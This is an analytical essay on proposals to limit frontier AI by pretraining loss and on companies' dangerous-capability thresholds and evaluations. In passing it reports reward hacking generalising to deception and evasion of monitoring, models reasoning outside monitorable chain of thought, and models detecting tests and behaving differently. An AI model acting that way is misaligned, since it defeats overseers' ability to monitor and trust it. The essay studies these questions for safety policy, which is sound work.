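*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how prediction loss is calculated. A tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

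Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.54. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 4.64, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from four or five equally likely options. If a better model raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.07 and the perplexity to 2.92.

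A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A compression program can store a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, or in three bits if the probability was 1/8. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test text, or 1.30 bits per token. A loss of 0.69 would mean 1.00 bit per token and make the compressed file about a quarter smaller.

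### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers don't build each of a model's abilities separately. Most of their many methods, he argues, use the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. This is close to what Epoch AI called the "deep" explanation of the general factor. It has some intuitive appeal, since a model that has inferred what a program does will be better at predicting its next line.

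Pachocki writes that a measure based on perplexity could be "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", because surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on compression (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky made the point more sharply, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Even if loss ranks models correctly, a regulator can't tell from a model's loss what the model can do.

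Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

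One reason to connect loss with this milestone doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. OpenAI researchers whom Pachocki helped to supervise found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower base-model perplexity reason better without writing anything down. A model that can solve a problem this way leaves a monitor less to read. But the researchers also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning, which is a separate threat to monitoring. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies.

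On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the suggested measure is again perplexity.

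Loss is an odd measure to use for a limit relative to human ability. Researchers could measure how well a person predicts the next token of OpenAI's code, but someone who did this badly might still be an excellent engineer. A loss of 0.70 therefore has no obvious human equivalent, and OpenAI would need another measure to work out how far a model at that level exceeds people.

### The recent fall in loss

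OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

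OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to reduce loss from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent rate. Safety researchers would therefore have very little time between two limits set that close together, unless the limits made companies stop.

The acceleration may be partly an artifact of the test. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more on code, so a test made of code would exaggerate their progress. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact but accepts that it could be.

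Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that ability is now growing seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were released almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's losses were hardly falling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that only OpenAI sped up then, because of its reasoning models, and that Anthropic had a similar speedup in late 2025.

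### Kaplan's reply and a reversed ranking

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks: loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

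On the first drawback, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. The methods note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic follows Epoch AI's approach but can add internal benchmarks to public ones. The table's figures for four OpenAI models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
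|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first on loss by a clear margin but third on the index, 12 points behind o3. If the companies had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. To stop o3 as well, they would have had to raise the limit to just above 0.902. At that level, a difference in loss of about 0.002 separates o3 from GPT-4o, which scores 22 points lower on the index.

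By a rough calculation, better prediction explains little of o3's lead over GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one of the 22 points in o3's lead. Most of the rest came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

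The reversal doesn't prove that o3 was more intelligent in every respect, because the index contains many reasoning benchmarks, which favor a model trained to reason. GPT-4.5 may well have been better at things the index hardly covers. The two models could be unranked relative to each other, with loss and the index accurately measuring different abilities.

There is still a good argument for limiting loss. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. On that view, GPT-4.5 had a better foundation than o3, and giving it the same reinforcement learning as o3 might have produced a stronger model than either. A loss limit would restrict what later training can build on. Loss therefore measures a model's potential, which matters to anyone planning a year ahead, even though it is a poor measure of what a finished model can do today.

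Loss can also rank models wrongly without any reinforcement learning, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues formally that choosing the model with the lower perplexity will not always select the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.51 every time, so it is always right, with a loss of 0.67. The second gives the right option a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.10 on the tenth. It is right only 90% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.24.

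### How much a loss limit would slow progress

If companies can keep improving models without lowering their loss, the effect of a limit on loss depends on how fast they can do it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the model's release date.

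The formula accounts for 90% of the variance in scores. Of two models with equal loss, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open models gained 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress (interval: 35% to 75%).

If the same held for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so models would gain about 14 points in two years instead of 27. Ivanov thinks this slowdown could still be worthwhile and might even be the right amount.

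But the true effect could easily be smaller. The 52% comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining, and Ivanov warns that the figure might be different if post-training and extra computation during use were the only ways forward. Companies would then move money and researchers into those methods. The sample also includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from inventing them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Their scores on Anthropic's index differ by 22 points, so if its units are similar to Epoch AI's, progress at nearly constant loss was more than three times as fast as Ivanov's estimate. Another invention of that kind would also improve models without breaking a loss limit.

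Kaplan's third drawback concerns the quality of the progress that a limit would still allow. During reinforcement learning, a model may find ways to earn reward that its developers never intended. According to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column on Kaplan's reply, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and evaded monitoring in situations it had never trained on. A limit that pushes companies toward more reinforcement learning could both slow AI down and make it less trustworthy. This objection is serious, but how serious depends on whether companies get better at designing rewards.

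Lorica notes that companies could also use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train models. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that any limit on the models themselves has this problem, because algorithmic progress keeps accumulating and someone can use all of it once the limit ends.

### Cheating on loss

Developers have always wanted a low loss, so they have had no reason to make it look worse than it is, but a limit based on loss would give them one. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

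A much smaller change would be enough in practice. Suppose a developer alters a model with a loss of 0.70 so that, on one token in a hundred, it assigns the correct token a probability about 500 million times lower than before. The loss on those tokens rises by 20, which raises the average loss by 0.20 to 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o's. If those tokens are some rare piece of formatting, hardly any users would notice the difference.

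Stein-Perlman considers this a strong reason to reject perplexity, since a company could raise it while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known test would be trivial but thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. Davidmanheim is probably right if an outsider runs the test. An auditor who tried the altered model on several kinds of text would find absurdly bad predictions concentrated on a few tokens. Subtler methods, such as training on less of the kind of text that appears in the test, would be harder to catch.

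### Why two companies' losses don't compare

Loss per token doesn't work as a common limit because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If the first company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,800, the models' losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. A lower limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first.

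Davidmanheim points out that the companies proposing to cooperate differ in this way. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make its models look much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that nobody had proposed such a comparison and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. If the passage has 6,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.195 per character. Ivanov made a similar correction for all 19 open models. The same issue may affect OpenAI's curve, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for that.

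The test text is a harder problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore thinks people can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, since models have less room to improve on text that is already easy to predict. A common limit would be set as a level of loss, so neither company could use the other's figures to check whether it had reached the limit.

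They can't solve this just by publishing a shared test. Once the text is public, it can end up in the training data, and a model that has memorized the test will have a very low loss on it. Ivanov avoided this by collecting text written after every model's training data ended, and found that code, web pages and miscellaneous text gave nearly the same result. That result also makes Ord's worry about code less pressing, at least for open models. An independent tester could do the same for the leading companies' models, using fresh text and measuring loss per character. The companies would have to give the tester access to their base models, which they usually keep to themselves.

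### What a limit needs from its measure

A limit only needs to ensure that no permitted model can do what the limit is meant to prevent. It doesn't need to rank the permitted models against each other, or the prohibited ones. This is a much weaker requirement than Pachocki's benchmark for general intelligence, so his proposal could succeed even if general intelligence isn't a single quantity.

Loss doesn't yet provide such a ceiling, because nobody knows the most that post-training can add to a model with a given loss. Companies could set the limit early to leave a margin, but the margin would shrink every year. If we combine Ivanov's 6.9 points a year with the rough exchange rate between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, companies would have to raise the minimum permitted loss by about 0.02 a year to keep ability constant. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single pair of models.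 Still, a limit that has to tighten every year is much harder to agree on than a fixed one.

A limit on a capability index would directly account for gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 140 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o1 and o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. But an index is an overall score, so a company could stay below the limit with a model that is outstanding at AI research and mediocre at everything else. Developers would also have to replace benchmarks as models master them, whereas Lorica notes that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. It is less of a problem for loss because a base model only has to predict text.

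Kaplan would track several measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third is the most relevant to his aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows the same approach, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest.

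| | Limit on loss | Limit on an index | Separate limits on several measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | After pretraining, with a forecast before it | After post-training | Partly after pretraining, partly later |
| Includes reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous model that could get through | One with a modest base and a lot of reinforcement learning | One that excels only at a dangerous task | One with a danger that nobody measures |
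| How a developer could cheat | Spoil some of the base model's predictions | Do badly on chosen benchmarks | Cheat on every measure it would otherwise fail |

Separate limits don't have to be weighted against each other if crossing any one of them is enough to stop a model, but they also stop more harmless models. Under a rule with both a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 140, GPT-4o would have been the only one of the four OpenAI models to pass. Companies could reduce false alarms by using loss as an early warning. If a model crossed the loss limit, they would have to examine it more closely during post-training, but the decision to stop would depend only on the later measures.

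In practice, loss is the only one of these measures that is nearly ready. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls perplexity "a natural metric" for tracking progress and setting limits. Researchers have much less experience measuring whether a model could evade monitoring. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the current evidence as preliminary and says there is no firm science of alignment yet. Companies that wait for a complete set of measures may have no limit during the months when loss is falling fastest.

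Some ways of slowing AI development don't require measuring ability. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment. According to Landymore, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait is the same however much the new model improves on the last, so Anthropic can apply it without a scale of ability, though it still has to decide which models count as frontier models.

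## Capability thresholds and dangerous-capability evaluations

The leading AI companies set separate limits for different dangers. Each has a safety framework that describes which harmful things a model might help someone do, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if the model can do them. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's is the oldest, but in May 2026 the company wrote that its framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

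### From a threat to a safeguard

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind studied several high-impact attacks and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step. It then considered how much those costs could fall with better AI.

The company next sets a threshold. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

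Testers then measure how close a model is to the threshold. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, describes a cyber benchmark with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and operational security. Google DeepMind tries to give its models the software and extra computation that a real attacker might use. It also sets an alert threshold a little below the critical level, to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' policies.

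If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind protects it better against theft and adds safeguards such as monitoring and user verification. Before releasing the model, the company must also produce a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Even a single domain involves several skills, and the model with the higher average score can be the less dangerous one. Suppose an attack has four independent steps and fails if any step fails. Model X completes each of the first three steps 90% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time, while model Y completes each step 70% of the time. X has the higher average (72.5%), but it completes the whole attack 15% of the time, compared with 24% for Y. A beginner would therefore be more dangerous with Y, but an expert who can do the fourth step without help would be more dangerous with X, which completes the other three steps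 73% of the time, compared with 34% for Y.

### Separate thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research

The table summarizes the main thresholds.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training make known types of weapon; replacing the rare experts needed for novel ones | High: helping novices create known threats. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or making a threat without human help | A lower level for significant harm and a critical level for severe harm (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
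| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Critical: doing so against many hardened critical systems, or devising new kinds of attack | One critical level |
| AI research | Replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Substantially accelerating AI progress; fully automating the work of any AI research team at Google |

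Google DeepMind also has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic has one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. None of the frameworks averages results across domains, so a model that crosses a biology threshold needs biology safeguards even if it is poor at hacking.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to ranking models on a single scale. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and matching safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The term "AI Safety Level" applied to both models and safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards, so that it could choose them by "specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories". In March 2025 it wrote that its thresholds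 "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

OpenAI also divided its category for model autonomy into three in 2025, partly because the parts needed different tests. Google DeepMind had separate levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research from the start, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. But the latest version of the framework combines misalignment and machine-learning research in one domain, so the trend isn't entirely toward separation.

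Companies can also apply safeguards by domain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. An overall ranking would rate the two equally, although a stranger could do much more harm with Mythos.

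### Choosing which models to test

Companies can't run every test on every version of a model, so they decide when to test again partly by comparing the new version with earlier ones. This comparison often treats capability as a single quantity.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months. The first version of the policy had set a three-month interval and required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would stay below the threshold even after some further scaling. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques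 couldn't predict one with confidence. This is a serious problem for any trigger based on effective compute, because a developer can know exactly how much a model has scaled without knowing how much closer it is to being able to help someone build a biological weapon.

Anthropic's current policy no longer uses a multiple. Anthropic must now publish an extra risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Like the EU's test for high-impact capabilities, the policy doesn't specify which capabilities count, so a model with average general gains and a large gain in virology might not qualify. Anthropic would still cover that model in the report it publishes every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models.

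Anthropic's rule for models it uses only internally is better designed. It applies when a model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those the company has already analyzed, so it can cover a model without a large gain in overall capability.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a model it calls Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and had no plans to release it. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress, but made a big jump on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave it few general skills because it was meant for internal work. A company that retested only after, say, a five-point gain on the index would not have retested this model, despite its large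 improvement at the work that matters most for self-improvement.

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has new abilities or material gains in performance that could undermine the earlier case for safety. To check for such changes, the company looks at the model's origin, size, kinds of input and output, and "performance on general capability benchmarks". It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability evaluations.

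General ability also helps determine which models get a full assessment. Google DeepMind defines frontier models partly as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". A small model built only for biology could fall outside that definition, just as such models can fall outside compute rules. The company says it may check models that aren't at the frontier, but doesn't promise to.

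### Clearing weaker models without a full test

A company may also test its strongest model, find it safe and conclude that its weaker models are safe too. This conclusion follows if the strongest model is at least as good as the others at every task, but not if it only has a higher overall score, because a weaker model could still be better at the dangerous task.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an argument of this kind in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any "less capable" Anthropic model automating any kind of research and development.

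The argument extends one result from a strong model to weaker ones, and from AI research to all research. The first extension is fairly safe if the weaker models are the strong model's predecessors and were worse at research too. The second assumes that AI research is among the first kinds of research a model would master. Anthropic's current policy makes a similar assumption. Its threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research, which it says probably suits AI systems' current strengths and is easier to assess. Testing only AI research is sensible for a language model trained heavily on code, but would be much riskier for a model trained to design materials or proteins.

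Overall comparisons become more tempting when specific tests stop working. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 in August than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability. Companies sometimes extend a conclusion to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a stated scope.

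### How often a general score misses a danger

We can estimate the risk of inferring safety from a general score. Suppose general ability and skill at one dangerous task are both normally distributed across models, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. The danger threshold is a score of 1 on the dangerous task. A new model has a general score of 0.5, so it looks well below the threshold to anyone who treats the two scales as one.

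If the two scores correlate at 0.73, the median correlation Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks, the model's expected score on the dangerous task is 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.37. Models with the same general score vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68. The threshold is 0.93 of those standard deviations above the expected score, so the model has about an 18% chance of crossing it. The table gives the chance for three general scores.

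| General score | Chance of crossing if the correlation is 0.9 | Chance of crossing if the correlation is 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| −0.5 | Less than 0.1% | 2% |

If we knew nothing about the model, we would put its chance of crossing the threshold at 16%, so with a correlation of 0.73, a general score of 0.5 gives no reassurance. The general score would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations below average to bring the chance down to 1%. With a correlation of 0.9, an average score would be enough.

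The chance of a miss also grows with the number of models. If a company clears ten such models without testing them, and errors are independent across models, the chance that at least one has crossed the threshold is about 66% with the higher correlation and 86% with the lower one.

Clearing a model without testing it for a dangerous capability is much safer when the company has tested a close relative. Suppose the tested model has a general score of 1 and scores 0.6 on the dangerous task, and the new model comes from the same base model. If the errors in predicting the two models' dangerous-task scores from their general scores have a correlation of 0.8, the new model's chance of crossing the danger threshold falls from 18% to about 4%. Google DeepMind is therefore right to consider a model's origin when deciding whether to retest. The advantage disappears if the new model has had further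 training on dangerous material, because it may then be much more dangerous than its relative.

All these figures depend on knowing the correlation between general ability and performance on the dangerous task. Companies would have to estimate it from models they have fully tested, so they can't rely on general scores from the start.

### A single scale inside the AI research threshold

The biology thresholds describe what a model can help someone do. The AI research thresholds depend partly on the speed of AI progress, so a company has to measure that progress before it can apply them.

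Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. The other is that AI doubles the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it means a doubling of overall progress, not of researchers' productivity. This choice makes the threshold depend more heavily on a single measure of capability.

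Faster progress in AI could bring every other danger closer at once, so an overall measure of progress is a natural way to track this risk. But whether the rate of progress has doubled depends on the scale used to measure it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. If figures like these come from a capability index, lengthening the recent part of its scale by 2% would raise 1.97 to 2.01.

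OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same difficulty. A model can cross it by making a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from o1 to o3. By Kaplan's figures, that step was a clear gain on Anthropic's index but barely lowered pretraining loss, so companies using different measures could disagree about whether a new model was a generation ahead.

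METR's findings show how uncertain it is whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's wider investigation as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave her personal view that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found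 most informative.

On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about the company's research and the second is about a single model. A threshold that a company can meet before any of its models does is a poor way to decide which models need safeguards. It makes more sense as a trigger for company-wide safeguards, which several of Anthropic's planned measures are, such as recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for threats.

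### The order in which models have crossed

If one quantity determined every danger, we could infer from a model's rank which thresholds it had crossed, once we knew where each threshold lay on the scale. Companies' recent assessments partly test this assumption.

In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the lower biology threshold but not the higher one, and that it was well below the company's own researchers at AI research. The model also had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any Anthropic had released. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company can't say whether the model would have crossed one before or after the lower biology threshold.

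OpenAI's doubts about cyber capabilities concerned its upper threshold, Critical. When it published its framework in April 2025, the company said its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. If a model reaches that threshold, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported that the company was slowing Astra's release.

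OpenAI's doubts about cyber and Anthropic's result in biology don't show that one company's models are better at hacking and the other's at biology. Being unable to rule out a capability is not the same as finding it, and each company set its own thresholds. Showing that each company's models are better in one area would require comparing two models against the same thresholds and finding that each crossed one the other hadn't.

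There is better evidence that a high overall rank doesn't settle whether a model poses a particular danger. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch AI's index in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher biology threshold. In one exercise, teams used it to work on a problem involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or how much a technical detail mattered.

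Mowshowitz complains that nobody has explained what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and says the company's judgments are based on "vibes". I think this is fair, since separate thresholds don't make the decision within each domain any more precise. If the evidence is unclear, an assessor may still be influenced by a general impression that the new model is only a little better than the last.

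### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

General ability can also distort tests meant to measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capabilities and training compute across dozens of models. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

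If a safety benchmark correlates with general ability at 0.9, a model that is one standard deviation more capable than another should score about 0.9 standard deviations higher on safety, even if nobody did extra safety work. Ren and colleagues propose that safety research focus on goals that researchers can separate from general capability in the data. Their proposal supports keeping separate scores, but only where the data show that they measure different things.

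A high correlation has the opposite significance for dangerous abilities, because if scores on a test of hacking skill rise with general ability, the general score gives better warning. The benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were meant to measure safety, so their finding doesn't show how closely general ability correlates with skill at making a weapon.

Anthropic's assessments from 2026 suggest that safety and ability can also move in opposite directions, so a safety score that simply followed general ability would not show such changes. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than its predecessors at coding and scientific reasoning, but its results on Anthropic's standard safety tests were mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less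 certain.

### General scores as a way to order the queue

Thorough tests take a lot of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an earlier edition of its comparison, lists ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4, including a trial of how much the model helped people acquire bioweapons. The exercise with Mythos 5.2 gave 32 people up to 16 hours each, a total of up to 512 hours before grading. Anthropic abandoned its three-month interval because teams were spending time repeating evaluations instead of improving them. A rule requiring every test for every minor update could make the tests worse for the same reason.

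A general score is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first. With a correlation of 0.73, the three models in the earlier table have a 56%, 18% and 2% chance of crossing the threshold, so a team with time for only one full test this week should start with the first. A mistake in the order only delays a test, as long as the company doesn't release any untested models in the meantime.

Whether a company should skip a test depends on how much damage a missed capability could cause. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as severe harm. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage if released without safeguards, and that a test would lead the company to prevent it. The expected damage from releasing such a model is $20 million. A test is therefore worth up to about $3.6 million for the model with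 an 18% chance of having crossed the threshold, and up to about $0.4 million for the model with a 2% chance. If a full test costs $1 million, the company should test the first model and can reasonably skip the second.

Companies can often run a cheap test in the relevant domain as a middle option between a general score and a full trial. OpenAI's framework combines automated evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper investigations, and Google DeepMind can run its lighter danger tests on new versions. Suppose a quick biology test correlates with the full trial at 0.9, while a general score correlates with it at 0.73. A model that scores 0.5 on the quick test then has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 18% for a model that scores 0.5 on the general measure. In the example above, a 10% chance still justifies the full trial, which would be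 worth about $2 million. But a model that scores −0.5 on the quick test has less than a 0.1% chance of crossing, and the company could release it without the full trial.

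## Ability profiles in place of a single score

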